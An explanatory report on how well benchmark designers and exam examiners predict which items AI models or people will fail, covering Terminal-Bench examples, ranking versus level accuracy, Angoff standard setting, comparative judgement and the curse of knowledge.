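# How well benchmark designers predict which tasks AI models will find hard

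## What it means for a task to be hard, and what a designer has to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A benchmark's designers, meaning anyone who writes, selects or rates its items, often have to judge how hard an item is before any model has tried it.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model works by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Bercovich, who reviews submissions to the benchmark, once wrote a task that asks the model to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The instruction is short, but the model has to rebuild the installation disc so that no pop-up requires a click, start the installation, watch the virtual disk grow for 30 to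 60 minutes, and then restart the machine without the disc. A designer has to predict whether a good model would succeed nine times in ten or never, with little to go on except their own experience of doing the job.

Safety evaluations rely on such answers. For example, an evaluator might give a model tasks that represent the steps of a cyberattack, and treat a pass as a sign of danger and a failure as reassuring. These conclusions are unreliable if the tasks are much easier or harder than their designer believed.

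### Hard for whom

The difficulty of an item is the share of a stated group that fails it. If 30 of 100 second-year chemistry students get a question wrong, its difficulty for second-year chemistry students is 0.3 and its solve rate is 0.7. Educational testing has long used the solve rate instead. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, give item difficulty as the proportion of examinees who answer correctly, and warn that it depends on which examinees took the test. Scheuneman and Steinhaus (1987), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Item Difficulty and Discrimination*, attribute difficulty to both the demands of the item and the abilities of the person answering, and note that two people may reach the same answer by different routes, one much harder than the other.

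An item's difficulty depends on the group attempting it. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people and six models answered the same 85 questions about images, such as how many regions a drawing contains. The people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of the models, got 9 questions right. Measured as the share of wrong answers, the set's difficulty was about 0.04 for the people and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Items can also be harder for people than for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), all three human judgments were wrong on 43 of the 200 Dutch word puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43.

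How hard a task is also depends on which AI model attempts it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the two leading models' task scores correlated at only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit for building exam questions about multiple sclerosis, counts how many of 12 models miss an item and calls the result "panel-dependent" because a different set of models could give a different count. The date matters too. Bercovich thinks many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second version of Terminal-Bench would be too easy now. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that a task that is hard in one attempt may be much easier in several. For agents, which are models equipped with tools that work through a task in many steps, difficulty also depends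 on the surrounding software. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) treats each combination of a model and its software as a separate test-taker, which gives 497 test-takers from 216 models.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, makes estimates of difficulty depend less on the particular group tested. But *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) found that some items ranked very differently in difficulty depending on whether the answers came from people or neural networks.

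The definition counts every failure, whatever the cause. Bercovich complains of tasks with "clerical" difficulty, where an agent does the real work and then fails because it put a dollar sign in a field where the scoring program expected a bare number. Krsteski and Meyer note that their difficulty estimates can also reflect overly strict scoring or an impossible task. A designer who predicts a failure rate is therefore also predicting the effect of unnoticed flaws in the task.

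### Getting the order right and getting the level right

Predictions of difficulty can be wrong in two largely independent ways. Suppose two designers, Ruth and Tom, each predict models' solve rates on five tasks, and the models then attempt them.

| Task | True solve rate | Ruth's prediction | Tom's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
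| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Ruth ranks the tasks correctly from easiest to hardest, but her mean is 0.3 too low, which is an error of level. Tom gets the mean exactly right but ranks the tasks in reverse, which is an error of order.

Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the true order. For n tasks without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each task's true and predicted places. Ruth's places all match, so S is 0 and her rank correlation is 1. Tom's places are off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so S is 40 and his rank correlation is 1 − 240/120, or −1. Guesses unrelated to the true order score around 0. A designer who swapped only tasks A and B would score 0.9, while one who swapped only A and E would score −0.6, so a single bad misjudgment can largely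 determine the result on a short list.

A designer's average error doesn't measure how well they can tell hard tasks from easy ones. Ruth missed by an average of 0.3 per task and Tom by 0.24, which makes Tom the better forecaster on that measure, but anyone who used his list to pick out the hard tasks would pick the easy ones.

Educational psychologists met the same problem when they studied how well teachers judge their pupils. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* credits Lee Cronbach with the point that judgment accuracy has more than one dimension, and separates relative accuracy (the ranking) from absolute accuracy (the level). In *Is Secondary School Teacher Judgment Accuracy Related to the Development of Students' Reading Literacy?*, Karing, Pfost and Artelt add differentiation, which is whether the judgments are spread as widely as the results. Ruth fails on this as well, since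 her predictions cover a range of 0.8 and the true rates a range of 0.4. Karing and colleagues explain that a single global measure mixes these biases together. The split into rank, level and differentiation is still the predominant way to measure teachers' accuracy, according to *A more comprehensive, more reliable multilevel approach* by Lohmann, Machts and colleagues (2025).

A method for predicting whether AI agents will succeed at tasks can score well without any information about which tasks are hard. Krsteski and Meyer showed this for a common score called AUC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. When they assigned the same difficulty to all 5,230 tasks, the AUC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones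 on almost any task, and distinguishing strong agents from weak ones raises the score. For their own results, they instead used rank correlation and the share of task pairs that a predictor puts in the right order.

Which error does more harm depends on the use. A designer who wants the hardest twenty items out of two hundred needs the order. An evaluator who wants to know what a score of 40% implies about a model needs the level. Errors of level are usually the easier ones to repair. Halve each of Ruth's predictions, add 0.55, and all five are correct, so measured solve rates for two of the tasks would have been enough to fix the other three. (Tom's exact reversal would be just as easy to fix, once somebody noticed it. The orderings that no rescaling can rescue are the scrambled ones, with a rank correlation near 0.)

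### What benchmarks use in place of difficulty

Until models have run, nobody has a failure rate for them. Designers therefore attach something else to the item and call that its difficulty.

A task's difficulty label is often an expert's opinion, usually about how hard people would find the task. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the labels in use and found that GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, averages two expert validators' ratings on a four-point scale. In Terminal-Bench, task writers mark their own tasks easy, medium or hard.

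Mathematics benchmarks tend to base their difficulty labels on school grades. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) describes how experts label competition problems on a scale tied to the age of the intended entrants. The AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12, for example, are American contests for pupils up to grades 8, 10 and 12. A grade indicates when students are expected to be ready for a problem, but two problems from the same contest can differ a good deal in how many entrants solve them.

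Some designers measure difficulty by counting the steps in a solution. For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used questions about Indian financial regulation, annotators sorted 406 items into easy, medium and hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. That count measures one route to the answer, and other solvers may take another. Helzerman and colleagues observe that a student well into calculus finds a derivative in fewer steps than a beginner who knows only the limit definition. Steps also differ in whether they depend on earlier results. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of operations in a terminal task from the number of times the solver must read one result before choosing the next command. A solver can put fifty independent operations into one script. Among tasks that people had written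 or reviewed, those with many operations but few points where the solver had to stop and read a result were no harder for models than tasks with few of either.

Answer length is closely related to the step count and measures how much writing a solution takes. Helzerman and colleagues treat it as a sign of effort. On one set of competition problems, they found that models wrote moderately longer solutions to problems that experts had rated as harder. But length also depends partly on a model's habits. They note that a reasoning model asked for 9 + 10 will probably write more than one step to check itself.

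Human pass rates measure performance, so they show directly how hard a problem was for the people who tried it. The organisers of the AMC publish the percentage of students who solved each problem. Ding and colleagues used these figures, along with attempt records from the chess site Lichess and the programming site Codeforces, to give each problem a numerical difficulty score. These people chose to enter a mathematics contest or play chess online, so the scores describe difficulty for a keen and practised group.

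For longer tasks, many designers use human working time as a measure of difficulty. Annotators for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 office and technical jobs on a desktop computer, estimated how long a skilled user would need for each, and the median was about 1.6 hours. Researchers also use working time to compute a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Working time measures how long a job takes someone who can do it, but it is a weak indicator of how many people could. It also includes labour that a model can do very quickly, such as Bercovich's example of cross-referencing a million lines of logs, which would take a person days and a model seconds.

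### Three kinds of evidence about designers' foresight

The studies that bear on how well designers predict difficulty compare quite different things, and it matters which.

The most common approach is to compare human difficulty labels with model results. Some labels predict those results better than others. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, accuracy was higher on questions that human experts had rated less difficult. On the questions about Indian regulation, however, accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of twelve models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human-based measures of difficulty with difficulty estimated from models' answers. It found weak positive correlations on ARC, a set of science questions, and mostly none or negative ones on the multiple-choice benchmark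 MMLU-Pro.

Difficulty labels can be accurate for people even when they don't predict what models find hard. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, that experts had placed at levels 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale of difficulty for people. The levels tracked human competitors' scores, with a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value, but the accuracy of six language models stayed flat across the three levels. Most of these models were small and none was built for extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

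Sometimes nobody has recorded whether a difficulty label describes how hard a task is for people or for models. Huang and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench 2.0 authors' difficulty ratings correlate at −0.46 with models' pass rates (negative because harder tasks have lower pass rates), compared with −0.07 to −0.11 for labels that language models set while generating tasks. The authors' ratings are clearly informative, but it is less clear whether they are forecasts. The guidelines for the benchmark's third version base difficulty on what a human expert finds hard, and Bercovich urges authors to try their tasks on several models first, so a rating may combine a judgment about people with some knowledge of how models performed.

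Comparisons of measured human performance with model results, like those for the image questions and the Dutch puzzles, involve no judgment of difficulty. They show the limit of predicting model results from human performance, because a designer who knew exactly how many people would fail each item, and used those numbers as the forecast, would do only as well as the comparison shows.

The only direct test of foresight is to record forecasts of how a model will do on each item and then check the model's answers. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built a website that did this for 28 questions. Players gave a probability that GPT-4 would solve each one, and the site scored them by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. On the results page that Carlini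 published, the average player did worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. Using the average probably makes the 50% strategy look better than it is, because a player who gives a 0.1% chance to something that then happens scores 6.9 on that question, and a few such players can raise the average a lot. Even so, the players forecast poorly. They were whoever visited the site, and benchmark designers might do better.

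*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) comes close to this kind of evidence. It measured how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing a model's answer to another. When a model failed an easier question, people thought it was unlikely to answer a harder one correctly. That inference is sound only if the questions people find harder also tend to be harder for the model.

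Designers very rarely record a difficulty forecast for each item before the first model run. This may be because the pass rates make forecasts unnecessary once the models have run. Research on automated prediction is also new. Krsteski and Meyer knew of just one earlier paper that directly studied how to predict the difficulty of agents' tasks in advance, and it covered only coding.

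## How well teachers and examiners predict which questions people will miss

Exam boards have long asked experts to estimate how many candidates will answer each question correctly. Many boards use these estimates to set their pass marks, and anyone with the exam results can check the estimates. Experts ought to find people easier to predict than AI models, since they teach people, mark their work and once sat similar exams themselves.

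### The Angoff method

The usual procedure, the Angoff method, is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) set out the steps in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. A panel of subject experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would get it right. Experts who find this difficult can instead estimate how many of 100 borderline candidates would get it right. The organisers average the estimates for each question, and the sum of these averages is the pass mark.

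Suppose three judges rate a five-question exam.

| Question | Ines | Omar | Petra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The pass mark is 3 out of 5. On a harder paper, the judges would give lower estimates and the pass mark would fall, so candidates wouldn't suffer for sitting the exam in a hard year.

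Many boards let examiners revise their estimates in further rounds. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes how a membership exam for British physicians used to do this. Examiners first made their estimates alone, without looking at the answers. They then met, the harshest and most lenient judges of each question explained their estimates, and everyone could revise. Finally, if the question had appeared in an earlier exam, the examiners learned how many borderline candidates had got it right and could revise again, so only the estimates made before this last step are forecasts.

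Checking the forecasts takes care because candidates aren't labelled as borderline. Researchers either compare the estimates with the solve rate of all candidates, which is usually higher than that of borderline candidates, or use item response theory to estimate how borderline candidates would have done. Partly for this reason, most studies report a correlation, which doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

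Karing, Lohmann and others who study teachers' judgment mostly ask whether teachers know which pupils will do well, which is a different task from judging questions. A teacher could rank a class perfectly by ability and still not know which question most of the class will miss.

### How accurate the estimates are

In 2004 Brandon reviewed 29 Angoff studies. According to Bramley and Benton (2017), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgment for linking cut-scores on two tests*, the panels' average estimates in these studies correlated at 0.61 with the real difficulty of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.16 from study to study. (This is Pearson's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

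To help interpret such a correlation, Bramley and Benton used the answers of 439 American pupils to a set of international mathematics questions. They drew small random samples of pupils, worked out each question's solve rate within the sample, and correlated it with the solve rate for all 439. A sample of one pupil typically gave a correlation of around 0.5, and ten pupils gave just under 0.9. If one pupil gives 0.5, two should give about 0.63, so the average expert panel predicts solve rates roughly as well as a sample of two pupils.

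*How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining* (Benton, 2020) describes a similar check on six GCSE mathematics papers, which English pupils take at about 16. Experts compared pairs of questions to judge which was harder, and more than 5,000 candidates sat each paper. The correlations between judged and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57, about what a single candidate's answers would give. The experts' judgements predicted the percentage of marks earned on a question to within a little under 20 points, against about 22 points if every question was assumed to be of average difficulty.

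Results vary widely between studies, and the subject seems to matter. In the early 1950s, Lorge and Kruglov had judges rank arithmetic questions from high school admissions tests. The judges got the order largely right, and Benton gives a correlation of 0.84 between the average ranking by four judges and the true solve rates. But their estimates of the solve rates themselves differed significantly from the true values, according to Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*.

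English usage proved much harder to judge. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar (1983) studied four test developers with 3 to 20 years of experience at Educational Testing Service, which ran the test. Over three training sessions of three hours each, they rated questions, discussed them, rated them again and then saw the true figures. The correlation between their combined ratings and the real difficulties never reached 0.50. Four more sessions followed, each on particular types of error, such as dangling modifiers. In the final test, the raters agreed very closely with one another, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 on the two sets of 50 questions. Bejar nevertheless concluded that they were still not accurate enough to replace trials with real students, which he thought would require a correlation of about 0.80.

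Bejar had expected the difficulty of grammar questions to be hard to predict. He argued that the difficulty of a mathematics question depends largely on the operation it requires, whereas a grammatical mistake can be obvious in one sentence and very hard to spot in another. His raters tried to find rules that would explain why some questions were hard, but said they had failed. Most benchmark items are probably more like his grammar questions than like school arithmetic, since many things can make them hard.

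Teachers have trouble estimating question difficulty even when they know the test-takers personally. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own 724 pupils would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers were more accurate about their pupils as a whole than about the borderline ones, but not very accurate about either. Tavakol and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that judges overestimate success on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. These estimates vary too little from question to question, which is the opposite of Ruth's error in the earlier example. Van de Watering and van der Rijt (2006), in *Teachers' and Students' Perceptions of Assessments*, likewise found that teachers correctly estimated the difficulty of only a small proportion of questions.

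Eight clinical teachers at Nottingham seemed to do better when Tavakol and colleagues had them rate the questions in two 90-question exams that 358 final-year medical students took. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.83 and 0.84 with the success rates that an item response model estimated for borderline students. Individual teachers' ratings differed from those rates by 0.14 on average.

This comparison favors the judges, though, because the researchers used each judge's own total to define what counted as borderline. A judge who was too lenient throughout wasn't penalized for it, so the 0.14 leaves out errors in how lenient or harsh a judge was overall. Single ratings could still be far off. On one question, two judges gave 0.80 and 0.75 where the model gave 0.31 and 0.36. Tavakol and colleagues also print 20 of the ratings by their most consistent judge on the first exam. These were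 off by 0.15 on average, whereas a rating of 0.60 for every question (the average of those 20 ratings) would have been off by 0.10. The 20 questions may not be typical of the exam, because such uninformative ratings are hard to reconcile with a panel correlation of 0.83.

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) trained ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates for two hours. The faculty members then estimated how borderline students would do on 120 multiple-choice questions, using the correct answers and the students' past grades. Their average ratings correlated at 0.437 with the share of the 73 students who got each question right, which is below Brandon's average. Five language models that received the same information reached 0.552. The researchers didn't test whether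 the difference could be due to chance, and both correlations compare estimates about borderline students with the results of all students.

### Three professors and 112 true/false questions

Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, studied a situation closer to that of a benchmark designer. They used 112 true/false questions from old exams at the University of Groningen, 59 from a bachelor's course on neural networks and 53 from a master's course on machine learning. Three professors who knew the subject but had never taught these courses estimated what percentage of students had answered each question correctly. The professors saw the correct answers and one example question with its true percentage, and took two and a quarter hours on average.

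The researchers compared them with Gemini 2.5, then one of Google's strongest models, which received the same instructions. They also trained statistical models on past results. The most successful type used nine language models' uncertainty about the answer to each question. As a baseline, the researchers predicted the average solve rate from past questions for every question.

The typical error in this table is the square root of the average squared miss, which counts large misses more heavily.

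| Forecaster | Rank correlation, neural networks | Rank correlation, machine learning | Typical error, neural networks | Typical error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Average of the professors | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
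| Same prediction for every question | none | none | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Model trained on uncertainty | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On neural networks, two of the three professors ranked the questions in an order unrelated to their actual difficulty. The third did a little better, but declined to rate 16 of the questions, presumably ones he or she would have misjudged. None of the professors had a smaller typical error than the baseline, which contains no information about which questions are hard.

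The professors did, however, get the overall level of difficulty right. Their average estimates were off by 0.001 on one exam and 0.010 on the other, in opposite directions. Lorge and Kruglov's arithmetic judges were better at judging the order than the level. Experts therefore can't be relied on to get the order right, although some of the literature suggests that they need help only with the level.

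The true/false format probably explains part of this. Guessing gets half of true/false questions right, so most solve rates lie between 50% and 100%, and questions that close in difficulty are harder to rank. The professors seldom predicted a rate below 50%, although fewer than 40% of students answered correctly on a few questions. When students do worse than chance, something in the question is misleading them, and the professors, who had the answer in front of them, apparently missed it. In a related study of 45 exam questions, Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) found that judges gave lower estimates for the questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

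The size of the gap between people and machines here is uncertain. A lecturer who teaches the course would know what the class had covered, and might well have done better than these three professors. The trained models look far better, but the researchers held back only about a fifth of the questions to test them, 12 for one course and 11 for the other. A rank correlation of 0.81 on 12 questions is unreliable, especially when it is among the best results from several methods. The professors' results don't have this problem, because the researchers scored them on every question the professors rated.

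### Averaging several judges

Averaging several judges' estimates usually makes them more accurate. Kolesnikova and colleagues report that in Lorge and Kruglov's 1953 study, individual judges' estimates correlated with the true solve rates at 0.40 to 0.85, while averaged estimates correlated at 0.80 to 0.87. A designer who asks only one colleague won't know whether that colleague's estimates are as accurate as the best judge's or as inaccurate as the worst judge's.

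How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k judges correlates at r with the truth and at c with each other judge, and all spread their estimates equally widely. The correlation of their average with the truth is then

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

If ten judges' predictions each correlate 0.4 with actual difficulty, their average would correlate 0.76 with it if the judges' predictions correlated 0.2 with one another, but only 0.50 if they correlated 0.6. Adding more judges adds little once they share most of their errors.

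In a small-scale example, the Groningen professors' estimates correlated moderately with one another, and averaging them brought no improvement. Bejar suggested that adding raters could in principle have given his panel the accuracy he wanted, but the panel's members already agreed almost perfectly, so averaging could remove little individual error.

Agreement between judges is therefore a poor check on their accuracy. In Kassab and colleagues' study, 65% of the variation in the faculty's ratings came from judges disagreeing about particular questions, and only 18% from differences between questions that the judges agreed on. The researchers used these figures to calculate a reliability of 0.53 for four judges, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Reliability here measures how similarly another panel would rank the questions, and both panels could be wrong. The five language models had a reliability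 of 0.82, higher than that of ten faculty judges, which Kassab and colleagues think may partly reflect similar training data.

Discussion among judges does not improve their estimates much either. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more after discussion, but their estimates were no closer to the candidates' actual results.

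### Comparing questions instead of rating them

Many researchers think people are better at saying which of two questions is harder than at estimating what percentage of test-takers will answer each correctly. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) asked judges from different backgrounds to rank mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, in sets of seven. The judges were reasonably successful, and neither their background nor the area of mathematics made much difference. Benton puts the median correlation between a single judge's ranking of one set and the questions' actual difficulty at about 0.8.

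Researchers usually combine many small comparisons into one list by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each question i a number dᵢ, chosen so that e^dᵢ / (e^dᵢ + e^dⱼ) matches as closely as possible the probability that judges call question i harder than question j. These numbers measure how hard the questions look. Converting them into solve rates requires results for at least some of the questions.

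Benton doubts that judges' comparisons work as well as the best correlations suggest. Correlations rise when the questions differ widely in difficulty, because a very easy question is easy to tell from a very hard one. He therefore went back to earlier studies and calculated the typical error, in percentage points, of solve rates predicted from the judges' comparisons.

| Test | Spread of true solve rates (standard deviation) | Correlation | Error remaining |
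|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, high school admission | 25.1 | 0.84 | 13.7 |
| SAT mathematics, sets of seven | 28.2 | 0.80 | 18.9 |
| GCSE biology | 23.4 | 0.50 | 20.3 |
| Vocational exam in administration | 22.4 | 0.34 | 21.4 |
| Vocational exam in road haulage | 16.9 | 0.18 | 16.9 |

The road haulage judges had a correlation of only 0.18, but their predictions had a smaller error than those of Attali's SAT judges, whose correlation was 0.80. The road haulage questions were more alike in difficulty, so there was less error to begin with. The judges removed none of it, while the SAT judges removed about a third of theirs. Benton concludes from the comparison that correlation alone can't show whether a method succeeded, which is true if the aim is to predict solve rates. For sorting questions from easy to hard, the SAT judges were the useful ones.

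It is still uncertain whether judges predict difficulty better by comparing questions than by rating them. Kolesnikova and colleagues found no study that had human judges do both independently on the same questions and scored the results in the same way. In Lorge and Kruglov's 1953 data, the same judges ranked the questions and estimated percentages, and the two sets of correlations were about equally high.

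### Whether real results improve judgment or replace it

Judges' estimates become much more accurate when they are shown how candidates did. In one study that Kolesnikova and colleagues cite, the correlation between an Angoff panel's estimates and the true rates was 0.34 after discussion and 0.66 after the judges had seen the results. But those results included the rates they were estimating, so copying them would have produced a correlation at least as high.

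Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, gave judges for a medical licensing exam accurate data on how examinees had performed on some questions and altered data for others. The judges substantially revised their estimates of difficulty in both cases, which suggests they were copying the figures rather than weighing them against their own understanding of the questions.

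Seeing real results for some questions seems to do little to help judges predict the difficulty of new ones, which is what a benchmark designer would need to do. Bejar's raters saw the true difficulty of each question straight after rating it, session after session, but did not become accurate. Lorge and Kruglov gave half of their judges the results for 30 of 150 questions and found no significant difference between the two groups. In their later study, the judges with extra information did slightly better, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 against 0.80 to 0.84.

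For the final test, Bejar gave the experts a table of the average difficulty of each type of grammatical error. Across all the questions, every expert's predictions were better than the table's averages alone. The experts must have been picking up on something else in the sentences, even if they couldn't explain what it was.

McManus and colleagues are more critical of expert judges. Citing two earlier studies, they write that examiners rely too heavily on past results when they have them, and that without them the judgments are "close to being random". The Groningen results for neural networks fit that description, but the claim is too strong in general. Panels whose judgments were close to random wouldn't average a correlation of 0.61, although some of the panels in that average may have seen results before judging.

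Real results can still repair errors of level afterwards, as they could with Ruth's predictions, without the judges having to revise anything.

### Usable pass marks from weak estimates

Critics have called for an end to the Angoff method since at least 1993, when the US National Academy of Education called it "fundamentally flawed" because it requires judgments that people can hardly make. Exam boards still use it widely. Defenders argue that nobody has found another method that is as easy to use and as well studied. They also argue that a pass mark is partly a decision about what standard to demand, so there is no true value against which to check the judges' estimates.

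The statistical defence is that a pass mark is a total, so errors on single questions can cancel out. Suppose the borderline candidates in the example with Ines, Omar and Petra actually solved the five questions at rates of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. These rates also add up to 3.0, so the pass mark is exactly right, even though the judges' order has a rank correlation of −0.8 with the true order. Cancellation becomes more dependable with more questions. If a panel's estimates for 100 questions are each typically off by 0.2, and the errors are unrelated, the total will typically be off by 0.2 × √100, or 2 marks.

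Kassab and colleagues' exam seems to support this. The faculty set a pass mark of 69.1% and the language models set one of 68.9%, even though their estimates had mediocre correlations with the questions' real difficulties. After the same adjustment for measurement error, the same 52 students passed and the same 21 failed under both marks. But the faculty and the models had all seen the students' past grades, which may have pulled them towards the same number, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

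Errors also cancel out less well on shorter exams. Benton calculated that for a GCSE paper with 30 questions and 60 marks, judgments of difficulty could only place a grade boundary within a range of about ten marks. He then randomly split another paper into halves 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half that experts considered harder was actually the easier one. That second paper was one of the two on which the experts' judgments had correlated best with the results.

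Benton's calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated, which he calls a best case. If every judge overestimates the chance of a correct answer by 0.05 on every question, the pass mark for a 100-question exam will be 5 marks too high, and adding questions increases the error in marks. The ten faculty members in Kassab and colleagues' study differed widely in what they expected of a borderline student, with average ratings from 59% to 81%. Averaging their ratings reduces much of the effect of these differences, but it doesn't correct a misconception they all share.

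Simulations that support the method tend to leave out this shared error. Shulruf and colleagues simulated 4,900 panels and concluded that about 15 judges of mixed expertise set a precise pass mark unless the exam is very short. Individual judges could be harsh or lenient, but these biases averaged out to zero, so large panels were bound to do well. Bramley and Benton simulated judges whose estimates correlated at 0.6 with the true values and had the right average. These judges still did worse than a statistical method that linked two exams using a random sample of 90 candidates for each. They did about as well only when the samples came from a few schools or the questions linking the exams were weaker.

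Examiners for the British physicians' exam used to combine Angoff estimates with limits, fixed in advance, on the share of candidates who could pass. In 9 of 24 sittings of the second paper, the estimates implied a pass rate outside those limits, so the examiners used the nearest limit to set the pass mark. The exam has since replaced the examiners' estimates with statistical equating, which uses questions from earlier exams to put new candidates on the same scale. McManus and colleagues found that results on the first paper predicted results on the second better after the change.

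When a benchmark designer forecasts the average score on a long benchmark, errors in judging individual tasks can cancel out, provided the designer doesn't generally overrate or underrate the test-takers. A safety evaluator whose conclusion depends on whether a model can do one particular task gets no benefit from this averaging.

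## Why knowing the answer makes a task look easier

Benchmark designers usually know the answer to an item before they judge how hard it is, because they wrote the item. The Groningen professors and the medical faculty in Kassab and colleagues' study also had the correct answers in front of them. Psychologists have found that people who know something overestimate how easily others will know it or work it out, a bias called the curse of knowledge. This bias should make predicted solve rates too high overall, and some experiments suggest that it also distorts the ranking of items by difficulty.

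### People can't simply disregard what they know

The earliest careful experiments were about history. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing else. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. This sentence gave a different outcome to each group, so three of the four groups read a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

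Students who didn't know the outcome of the war between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events, and in all of them people gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected how relevant particular facts seemed. The description of the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one group, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

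Some change in the estimates is reasonable, because what happened is evidence about what was likely to happen. Fischhoff's next two experiments removed that reason by asking students to disregard the outcome they had read. In one, they had to answer as if they hadn't known it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known it. The reported outcomes still gained 9.2 and 8.7 points, which isn't significantly less than 10.8. A designer who knows the answer and has to predict how people without it will do is in much the same position as the students in the last experiment.

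Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave the problem its name, which they credit to Robin Hogarth, and a way to measure it. Let U be the average forecast of people who lack some piece of information, K the forecast that somebody with the information would make, and G an informed person's guess at U. They assume that

G = wK + (1 − w)U, so w = (G − U) / (K − U).

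An informed person with w = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and one with w = 1 assumes that everybody has it. Suppose people expected a company to earn $3.00 a share and it earned $4.00. Someone who knows the real figure and guesses that the others had predicted $3.30 has a w of 0.3.

In one experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight companies from the start of 1980 and predicted each company's earnings for the year. Other students later read the same reports with the true earnings filled in, and earned a dollar whenever they guessed the first group's average prediction to within 10%. Their guesses were biased towards the true earnings, and students who learned the group's actual average after every guess were no less biased than those who got no feedback. A further 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the true earnings and showed no bias, so knowing the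 earnings caused the bias.

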